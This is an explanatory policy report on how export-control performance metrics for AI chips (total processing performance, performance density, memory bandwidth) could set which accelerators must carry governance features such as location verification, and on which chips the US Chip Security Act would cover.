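# Performance cutoffs for deciding which AI chips must carry governance features

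## Why does a rule on governance features need a performance cutoff?

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the large matrix calculations that AI models need, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Governments and researchers have proposed that some accelerators carry governance features, meaning functions in the hardware, firmware or software that let an outside party verify or limit a chip's location or use. A rule requiring these features has to define which chips it covers, because phones, cars and games consoles also contain chips that can run some sort of AI model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. The usual way to separate such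 chips from the rest is a performance cutoff, which requires the features only on chips at or above a stated level of performance.

### Training, inference and clusters

Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers (often hundreds of billions) that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Most accelerators can do both. A single answer needs one chip or a modest group of chips, whereas training a frontier model (one at or near the limit of current capabilities) is one enormous calculation.

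Nobody trains the largest AI models on one chip because it would take too long. The H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. One H100 would take about 3,000 years to perform that many operations. A hundred thousand H100s would take twelve days at full speed, and several weeks in practice.

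Dividing the work only helps if the chips can exchange results quickly, because each one regularly needs the others' results to continue. O'Gara and colleagues therefore call high-bandwidth communication between accelerators a key requirement for state-of-the-art training. Policy concern centres on clusters of the size leading developers use, for which they give more than 100,000 H100s as an example.

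### The features, and which of them exist

Location verification gives evidence of where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, cannot answer a Singapore server in less than about 17 milliseconds, whatever its owner does to the software. A smuggler can only delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away. The check fails, however, if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses another machine to answer in its place.

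Usage reporting describes what a chip has been doing, such as how much computation it contributed to a training run. It builds on attestation, a signed statement from the chip that identifies it and the firmware it is running.

An operating licence is a cryptographic permit that a chip needs to work and that a regulator must keep renewing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the research institute RAND in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires.

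Tamper protection stops the owner from removing the other features or feeding them false information. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure around the accelerator and a "guarantee processor", a separate security chip that verifies claims about the accelerator's use and can enforce rules on it.

Basic attestation and simple location checks exist now. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that a software-only timing scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks, claims they are precise to about 50 miles. But a chip in a crate or a warehouse doesn't respond to signals, so IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests combining the checks with video or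 on-site inspection.

Nvidia offers a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which reached general release in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). A program on the customer's servers reports the GPUs' inventory and health. Nvidia says the service offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, its two newest data-centre generations, and not on the generation that includes the H100. An Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the company's location feature would estimate a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

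Customers could at first decline Nvidia's monitoring software, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, which also reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. One frontier training cluster has about 100,000.

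The stronger features are still designs. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for readiness and classed on-chip metering of computation, hardware off-switches and governance-grade licensing as technically plausible but without a working prototype. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* includes a statement from Nvidia that neither it nor any remote actor can disable its GPUs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a tamper-proof enclosure with location attestation that fits alongside an existing chip would take one to two years to develop, and another year to mass-produce and retrofit. For metering inside the chip itself, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development and four more years before enough chips have it. These estimates may be optimistic, since *Verifying International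 Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the hardware security problems of on-chip verification as severe and unsolved.

### A line for selling and a line for building

The cutoffs now under discussion come from export control. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. It identifies these chips mainly through 3A090, an entry on the export-control list that defines them by processing speed and by that speed relative to chip area. This is a sales cutoff, which determines who may buy a chip, while a feature cutoff determines what the chip must contain.

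Legislators and researchers have begun to use the export-control cutoff to decide which chips must carry governance features. The Chip Security Act originally called for security mechanisms on exported products covered by 3A090 and its companion entry 4A090, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. In December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence legislation. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also regard 3A090 as a useful starting point for an international agreement, though they do not propose using its exact thresholds.

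Borrowing the threshold from the export rules is convenient because the number already exists and chipmakers already classify their products against it. Governance features would also fill a gap in those rules, which, as Ansari points out, assume that chips can be checked after sale but provide no way to do it. Aarne and Petrie believe that the October 2023 version of 3A090 covered the relevant chips, because widespread smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. The smuggling is decent evidence that the rule covered the chips Chinese buyers most wanted, but much weaker evidence that everything below the threshold can safely go without monitoring, which is the judgement a feature cutoff requires.

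A feature requirement also puts its costs on different people than an export control does. When BIS refuses an export licence, the maker loses a sale in one market. A feature built into the silicon generally goes into every unit of that model, because the factory makes identical chips before anyone assigns them to buyers, so a US hospital pays for it too. But the amount may be small, and if a feature is cheap, the cutoff can be far lower than any government would set for a sales ban. Aarne and Petrie make this argument for a registry of data-centre chips, which they say would cost little to manage and would make closer oversight much easier later if some of the registered chips turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

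The two kinds of cutoff also differ in how soon a change takes effect. BIS can lower a sales cutoff and stop the next shipment. If a government lowers a feature cutoff and the feature is in hardware, the change affects only chips that engineers have yet to design or modify. For chips already in data centres, Aarne and Petrie would use a census and, for some fraction of them, recall and retrofitting.

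### Two ways to misplace the line

A cutoff set too high leaves usable compute uncovered, while one set too low burdens the people who make and own chips that pose little risk. In an invented example, a company sells four chips, and their performance is scored so that the flagship gets 100.

| Chip | Performance per chip | Units sold a year | Total capacity | Chips covered if the line sits just below this one | Share of capacity left uncovered |
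|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship data-centre chip | 100 | 100,000 | 10 million | 100,000 | 50% |
| Mid-range data-centre chip | 40 | 100,000 | 4 million | 200,000 | 30% |
| Workstation card | 10 | 300,000 | 3 million | 500,000 | 15% |
| Laptop chip | 1 | 3,000,000 | 3 million | 3,500,000 | 0% |

If the cutoff is just below the flagship, the company has to equip 100,000 chips a year with governance features, and the rule doesn't cover half the computing capacity it sells. A buyer who wanted the equivalent of 10,000 flagships without governance features could order 25,000 mid-range chips, a quarter of that chip's yearly output. Lowering the cutoff to include the mid-range chip adds another 100,000 chips to the rule and reduces the uncovered share to 30%, which looks worthwhile. Lowering it again adds 300,000 workstation cards, most of them used by architects and film editors, and reduces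 the uncovered share by only 15 percentage points. The last step adds three million laptop chips for the same 15-point reduction.

The final column overstates what is at stake near the bottom of the range. Three million laptops are scattered among their users and connected through home internet, and Aarne and Petrie think that training very powerful models across large numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible. Decentralised training does work on a smaller scale. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far from the frontier, but they are a reason to give the laptop capacity some weight.

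The right cutoff also depends on the feature. A location check that arrives as a free software update might be tolerable on the workstation cards. An operating licence that could halt an architect's machine mid-job is much harder to justify there. And the example assumes that the company doesn't change its products, but it might respond to a cutoff of 100 by redesigning a chip to score 99.

### Why measure the chip when the concern is the cluster?

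The concern is about large numbers of fast chips used together, not a single chip. O'Gara and colleagues want governance to concentrate on frontier developers with very large numbers of chips and to mostly leave start-ups and academic researchers alone. A rule could refer directly to clusters or uses, and some rules do. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The 2023 executive order also required reporting of clusters with fast networking and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 H100s.

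Those rules apply to developers and data-centre operators, who know what they have built and what they run on it. Regulators still depend on the figures these companies report, as Ansari observes. A chipmaker knows less about how its products will be used. When a chip leaves the production line, it has no owner and belongs to no cluster, and it could later train a language model, simulate the climate or sit unused as a spare. But its peak performance follows from its design, so an engineer can calculate it before production starts. An inspector can also test a sample at the factory, and resale does not change the figure.

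The main alternative is to sort by buyer or intended use, which Aarne and Petrie call targeted deployment. Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds can work this way because Fleet Intelligence is software that the customer installs after delivery. With a hardware feature, the maker would need two versions of the chip and some assurance that the version without the feature stayed with the buyer who ordered it. Smuggling makes that assurance hard to give. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia typically imports the GPUs legally, then someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears.

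Per-chip performance affects what a cluster can do. Someone who builds with chips a tenth as fast needs ten times as many, with links, power and floor space to match. The relation is loose because memory and networking matter as well as arithmetic speed, and because a patient buyer can accumulate weaker chips. Aarne and Petrie would handle that accumulation separately, by inspecting or capping large clusters of chips that lack the features, and by tightening the cap if those clusters proved more capable than expected.

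## How are processing performance, performance density and memory bandwidth measured?

US export rules assess an AI chip on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, weighted by the precision of the arithmetic. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon. Both formulas are in the technical notes to entry 3A090, which is printed in full in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) still relied on those notes in January 2026 for its policy on chip sales to China. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its attached memory, is not part of 3A090's test for processors, although it often determines how fast a chip can run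 a trained model.

### Total processing performance

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiply-accumulate operations, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). The formula for TPP starts from how many of these a chip can do:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The formula doubles this because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure a datasheet gives in teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

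Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, has 432 matrix units. Each performs 256 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the clock runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles per second.

1. 432 × 256 × 1.41 billion is about 156 trillion, so MacTOPS is 156.
2. 2 × 156 = 312 teraflops, which is the figure on Nvidia's datasheet.
3. 312 × 16 bits = a TPP of 4,992.

The newer H200 performs about 989.5 teraflops at 16 bits. Its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, a little over three times the A100's.

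Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. The bit length is still 16, because only the inputs to the multiplication count. If the two inputs differ in size, the larger one counts. A chip that supports several formats gets the highest TPP that any of them produces. The A100 does 624 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which again gives 4,992, but only 19.5 trillion at 64 bits, which gives 1,248, so its TPP is 4,992. Multiplying by bit length puts the formats on one scale, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same TPP from both formats.

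The notes require the figure for dense matrices, in which the chip performs every multiplication. Recent Nvidia chips can skip some multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a regular pattern (two in every group of four), which doubles their theoretical peak speed. Nvidia's datasheet for the H200 gives 1,979 teraflops at 16 bits, with a footnote that this assumes sparsity. Using that number would give a TPP of 31,664, twice the correct value.

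These details are in the notes because the first version of the measure was ambiguous. The October 2022 rule used "bits x TOPS" and did not define an operation. Companies complained that the industry had no consistent definition either. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted the criticism and replaced the measure with TPP. Counting a multiply-accumulate as one operation instead of two would halve a chip's score, enough to move an A100 across a cutoff.

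TPP depends on the manufacturer's own claims because, under the notes, MacTOPS is assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer gives in a manual or brochure. For sales to China under the January 2026 policy, an independent US laboratory must also confirm the specifications, which it can do by testing a sample from each batch.

A factory that makes chips for other companies may have only the designer's word for a chip's TPP. The 2025 version of 3A090 therefore gives factories a cruder measure, the number of transistors. A factory must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the top tier, 3A090.a, unless an approved or authorised designer attests to its performance or the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is higher for chips without high-bandwidth memory. To estimate the count, the factory can multiply the die's area by the number of transistors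 that its process fits into a square millimetre. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors take up 300 square millimetres. The factory can make this estimate without trusting the customer, though it may be well above the true count.

### From link speed to density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created 3A090, which tested how fast a chip calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips, but not its performance density. Kendler, then the official in charge of export administration, gave the thresholds in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) as 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits (a TPP of 4,800) and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second. A chip had to meet both to fall under the rule.

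Including interconnect bandwidth made sense because a fast chip with poor links is less useful in a large training cluster. The test also kept the rule narrow, and Kendler said BIS had designed the rule to apply only to the most advanced chips.

The rule applied only to chips with both properties, so a chipmaker could avoid it by reducing either one, and reducing link speed hurt performance less. Nvidia's A800 had the A100's arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Suppose a chip must send 140 gigabytes of results after every five seconds of calculation. Those link speeds count both directions, so the A100 can send 300 gigabytes per second and finishes sending in 0.47 seconds, while the A800 can send 200 and takes 0.70. Each cycle takes about 4% longer on the A800, or less if engineers overlap sending with calculating. Real training runs vary, but the example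 shows how a chip could lose a third of its link speed and remain nearly as good for training.

BIS similarly found that some chips outside the 2022 rule offered nearly the same training capability as those inside it, and in October 2023 it dropped the link test. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) attributed the change to public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of the earlier rule. BIS told one commenter in the 2023 rule that it was keeping the link parameter, but the thresholds it adopted do not include it.

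Removing the link test was enough to cover the A800, because its TPP was already above 4,800. But buyers could still purchase a larger number of smaller chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as the reason for adding performance density. If Nvidia divided the H200's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800. Because TPP and area would both fall to a quarter, each chip's performance density would be the same as the H200's.

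### Performance density and the area that counts

Performance density is TPP divided by "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a chip may contain several. The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Factories use these transistors at the 16- and 14-nanometre generations and below.

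The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres and the H200's measures 814, and both have non-planar transistors.

- A100: 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04
- H200: 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.45

The H200 has more than three times the TPP with slightly less silicon. The gain comes partly from a newer manufacturing process and partly from units that do more arithmetic per cycle.

Performance density counts only the area of non-planar dies, which stops designers from lowering a chip's score by adding cheap planar silicon to the package. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,000 and 500 square millimetres of non-planar silicon has a performance density of 8. If all area counted, adding 800 square millimetres of planar silicon would reduce that to about 3. However, the definition does not require the non-planar silicon to do anything useful, so a designer willing to pay for more of it could still lower the score.

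### What each threshold catches

3A090 combines the two measures in four ways. The example chips are all Nvidia data-centre products, with scores calculated from their dense 16-bit speeds and die areas.

| Part of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density | What it catches | Example (TPP; density) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | The most powerful chips, however large | A100 (4,992; 6.0) |
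| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Smaller chips about as dense as an A100, which a buyer could combine | L4 (1,936; 6.6) |
| b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Mid-range chips, including fairly inefficient ones | A30 (2,640; 3.2) |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Slower chips that are still fairly dense | A40 (2,395; 3.8) |

The Bureau of Industry and Security treated the "a" group as the greatest security concern. It added the "b" group because a buyer with enough money could still train large AI systems on those weaker chips. The L4, a 72-watt card that Nvidia sells mainly for inference and video, has less than half the A100's TPP, but the density test puts it in the same group because its die is small.

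For chips below a TPP of 4,800, the thresholds apply only if someone designs or markets the product for data centres. For those products, the thresholds amount to a minimum size:

| TPP of a data-centre chip | Density must stay below | Applicable area needed to stay outside 3A090 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | No limit | Any |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 | More than 500 mm², rising to about 750 mm² |
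| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 | More than 1,500 mm², rising to about 3,000 mm² |
| 4,800 or more | No exemption | None is large enough |

A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs a die of about 750 square millimetres to stay below the performance density threshold of 3.2 and outside the rule (2,400 ÷ 3.2 = 750). Current lithography machines can print a die of at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so the designer must use nearly a full-sized die to get 15% of an H200's TPP. Nvidia's H20 is one such chip.

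Above a TPP of 2,400, the required area is more than 1,500 square millimetres, which is larger than any ordinary single die. The practical ceiling for a single-die data-centre chip is therefore 2,400, not the better-known 4,800. A designer could exceed it by putting several large, slow dies in one package. At a TPP just under 4,800, that package would contain nearly four times as much silicon as an H200 but deliver less than a third of its TPP, so it would be expensive for its performance.

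The thresholds do not cover some capable chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its largest language model of 2020, on Nvidia's V100, which performs 125 teraflops at 16 bits on an 815-square-millimetre die. The V100's TPP is therefore 2,000 and its density about 2.5, which puts it outside all four parts of 3A090. The 1,600 floor also limits the protection against splitting a chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia divided an H200 into ten chips instead of four, each would have a TPP of 1,583 and the rule would cover none of them. The extra links, boards and assembly would make ten small chips cost more to use than one large chip, but the density test would not add to that cost.

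### Memory bandwidth

A processor spends much of its time idle until data arrives from memory. Large AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and connect to it through thousands of parallel lines. The H200 has 6,144 lines, and each carries about 6.25 billion bits per second. Multiplying these figures and dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes gives a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

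The January 2026 policy, which limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP, defines "total DRAM bandwidth" as the combined rate at which data moves between the processor and its DRAM, the usual kind of working memory. This includes HBM inside the package and separate memory chips outside it, such as those on graphics cards. Interconnect bandwidth is the combined rate in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, except connections to other chips in the same package. If an exporter leaves any memory traffic out of the interconnect figure, it must include that traffic in the DRAM figure, so the bandwidth is still counted when the memory is farther from the processor.

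The memory test in 3A090 applies to HBM sold separately from a processor. It covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the package or stack. A stack of HBM3, the generation Nvidia put in the H100, carries about 819 gigabytes per second and occupies roughly 120 square millimetres. That is close to 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, well above the threshold.

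### Why bandwidth limits text generation and TPP limits training

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and perform about two operations with each parameter. During training, the whole text already exists, so the chip can read a set of parameters once and apply it to thousands of tokens together.

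Take a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, on a single H200. The parameters occupy 70 gigabytes, and one token requires about 140 billion operations. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits.

| Task | Time to read the parameters | Time for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Generate one token for one user | 70 ÷ 4,800 seconds = 14.6 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds |
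| Process 8,192 tokens of training text together | 14.6 milliseconds | 580 milliseconds |

When it generates text for one user, the chip spends about 200 times as long reading as calculating. It can't exceed about 69 tokens per second, however fast its arithmetic units are. In training, the arithmetic takes 40 times as long as the reading, and faster memory would hardly help. (The training figure covers only the first half of a step, in which the model makes its predictions. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic again, and developers spread the work over many chips, but the arithmetic still dominates.)

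If the chip's TPP were cut to just under 2,400 and its memory left unchanged, the arithmetic for one token would rise to about half a millisecond. That is still far below the 14.6 milliseconds spent reading memory, so a single user would notice almost nothing. The batch of training text would take 3.8 seconds instead of 0.58. A cutoff based only on TPP therefore reflects much of a chip's value for training but very little of its speed in answering one person.

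Companies rarely run a model for one person, though. If a chip generates text for 200 users at once, it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, and the arithmetic takes about as long as the reading. TPP then starts to matter for generation too. But each conversation has its own store of intermediate results, which the chip must read again for every new token, so bandwidth matters more as conversations get longer. Processing a prompt resembles training, because all its tokens are available from the start. A service that summarises long documents may therefore depend more on TPP than one that writes long answers.

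### What the measures miss

TPP is a peak figure, and no large training run reaches it. Meta reported reaching 38% to 43% of peak speed when it trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. Achieved speed depends on the software, the network and the skill of the engineers, so it can differ considerably between two chips with the same TPP. A test of achieved speed would be more realistic but worse as a legal definition, because the result would change with every software update and a manufacturer could supply poor software for the test and better software afterwards.

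TPP can understate or overstate a new chip's advantage, depending on the number format a developer uses. Nvidia rates its B200, from the generation after the H200, at about 2,500 dense teraflops at 16 bits, 5,000 at 8 bits and 10,000 in FP4, a 4-bit format. All three give a TPP of 40,000, which is 2.5 times the H200's. But the H200's matrix units have no 4-bit mode, so a developer whose model works well at 4 bits gets five times as many operations per second from the B200 as from the H200 at 8 bits. TPP halves that ratio because it weights operations by bit length. Nvidia's later B300 does about 15,000 teraflops in FP4, which raises its TPP to 60,000, but its 8-bit speed stays at about 5,000, so a developer who trains in 8 bits gets none of the apparent improvement.

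Memory doesn't affect TPP or performance density. The H100 and H200 have essentially the same processor, so they score the same on both, but the H200's memory holds 141 gigabytes against the H100's 80 and is over 40% faster. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it requires at least two H100s but just fits on one H200, with almost no room left for users' conversations.

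Since October 2023, the speed of chip-to-chip links hasn't counted either. An H200 exchanges data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes per second, but a version without those links would have the same TPP and density. Leaving out link speed makes the score harder to manipulate, but it also means that a chip meant for large clusters is treated like one meant to work alone. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a bill introduced in April 2026, would restore link speed as a criterion and add memory bandwidth. A memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second would be enough for the bill to cover a data-centre chip.

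Putting several dies in one package raises TPP without changing density. Two A100 dies in a single package would score 9,984, twice the score of each die separately, but the density would remain 6.04 because the area also doubles. The B200 consists of two large dies. Since TPP applies to the packaged product, a cutoff can cover two dies packaged together but miss the same dies packaged separately, even if they do similar work. Fast connections inside a package make the combined chip more useful than two separate ones, so some difference in score is reasonable, but the formula does not account for the speed of those connections.

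Neither formula includes energy. An H200 draws up to 700 watts and an A100 up to 400. Matching one H200's TPP takes about 3.2 A100s, which together draw nearly 1,270 watts at full power, so a buyer who relies on the older chips uses about 80% more electricity for the same peak performance. Performance density partly reflects energy efficiency, because newer manufacturing processes usually improve both, but a designer can also save power by running a large chip slowly, which lowers its density. Companies that apply to sell chips to China under the January 2026 policy must report peak power consumption and the capacity of memory inside the package, although the policy limits neither.

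## Which chips would current bills and proposals cover?

The Chip Security Act, the US bill closest to making governance features compulsory, covers products by export-control category and sets no performance cutoff of its own. The thresholds in 3A090 would therefore decide which exported chips need some way to show that they have not been smuggled. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he proposed adding a revised text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), to the annual defence bill.

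### What counts as a covered product

The June text covers products classified under 3A090, under 4A090 (the matching entry for computers that contain 3A090 chips), or under 5A002.z and related ".z" entries. The .z entries cover products that belong mainly to another category, such as encryption hardware, but reach the performance levels of 3A090 or 4A090. Without them, a server with strong built-in encryption could fall outside the bill because of how its maker classified it. The definition also includes "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", which may let the Commerce Department add a chip that narrowly misses the thresholds, though the text doesn't define how similar a product must be.

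Because the bill refers to all of 3A090, it covers mid-range data-centre chips such as Nvidia's A30 as well as the A100 and H200. It doesn't cover the V100 or the H20 unless Commerce treats them as substantially similar. Read literally, the definition also includes high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, which falls under 3A090 but can't respond to a location check.

The bill excludes central processing units, network switch chips and anything that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres. The data-centre condition makes the bill narrower than 3A090, which includes some powerful chips regardless of their market. Commerce would have to revise the definition routinely to keep it limited to data-centre products. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have allowed Commerce to make such changes but not required it to.

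Because the bill is linked to 3A090, its cutoff changes when 3A090's does. If BIS raised the 3A090 thresholds to allow more sales, the chips that fell below them would probably lose the security requirement too, even though the government would have more reason to want to know where those chips go.

The requirement applies only when someone exports a chip or transfers it within or between foreign countries. A chip sold within the United States needs no security mechanism, so if its buyer later smuggles it to China, it may have nothing that would reveal the move.

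### What a covered chip would need

A covered chip would not necessarily carry a governance feature. The June text defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include any of these:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable;
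- location checks in which the chip replies to a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms, or combinations, that Commerce thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce would choose among these and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. One H200 might therefore be subject to a software check and another to an annual visit from an auditor.

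Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound. An operator who knows the audit date can borrow chips to fill the gaps in a rack, although serial number checks would make that harder.

The 2025 and 2026 versions differ in several other ways.

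| Provision | 2025 versions | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must verify | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| First requirement | Within 180 days of enactment (May); within one year (July draft) | Within one year |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year (May) | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
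| Reports of diversion or tampering | Licence holders must report promptly | Commerce may create a reporting duty |
| Notice to Congress before a waiver | Seven days (July draft) | 30 days |

The bill also weakened between March and June 2026. The March text, as Rehman quotes it, called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable" and for a final rule with a reporting duty. In the June text, verification must be consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, and the reporting duty is optional. A Reuters explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes a bill that would make chipmakers notify the government of suspected diversion, which is firmer than the June wording.

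If the President signed the June text at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a report on suitable mechanisms by late July 2027, 210 days later. Proposed regulations would follow by late September, and the final rule and the requirement itself by the end of December. The stronger mechanisms could take until about the end of 2030, since Commerce would have two years for the first assessment and two more to act on it. Commerce could move faster, but Nvidia has been replacing its flagship chip about every one to two years, so several new generations could ship before any stronger requirement applied.

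Both the July 2025 draft and the June 2026 amendment state that the Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that stops a chip from working outside a set area) or anything else that could hinder the chip. They say the same of location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The 2026 version adds that the Act does not direct Commerce to apply the rules to chips in the United States. These clauses limit what the Act itself orders but do not ban Commerce from taking these steps, and the amendment leaves Commerce's other export-enforcement powers unchanged.

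The change to the hardware clause helps location checks. The July 2025 draft did not direct Commerce to mandate any "hardware-based" location mechanism, which might have excluded checks that rely on a secret key stored in the chip. The June 2026 text refers only to physical changes, so Commerce could require software that uses a key already in the chip. The 2025 draft also listed workload verification (checking what a chip is computing) and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function as subjects for study, but the 2026 text mentions neither.

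Commerce could also waive any requirement. The Secretary would first have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. The conditions are joined by "and", so the Secretary apparently has to make all three findings and give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis. The July 2025 draft instead let Commerce waive requirements after trying a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Under either version, chipmakers could argue for a waiver if Chinese competitors sell large numbers of chips without such mechanisms.

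### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In November, congressional negotiators circulated revised language from it and other chip bills for the defence package (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include this language in the package. Eastland reported that the package was still unreleased and that neither chamber had passed it.

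The text has not been released, so nobody outside the negotiations can confirm that the definition of covered products is unchanged. Eastland's sources said the bills had undergone "minimal changes", and her summary, in which advanced chips sent abroad need location tracking or inventory monitoring, fits the June version. But the definition is only a few lines long, so even a change that negotiators consider minimal, such as deleting "substantially similar items", could determine whether Commerce may apply the requirements to the H20.

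### The argument over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill, saying its requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site that drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review. PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* noted in May 2025 that Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its products after sale. Nvidia also disputes the need for such measures, and in October 2026 it described known diversion as insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

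The bill's sponsors replied that the technology existed. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could comply, but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account, and because Foster has an interest in the bill, his recollection alone is weak evidence.

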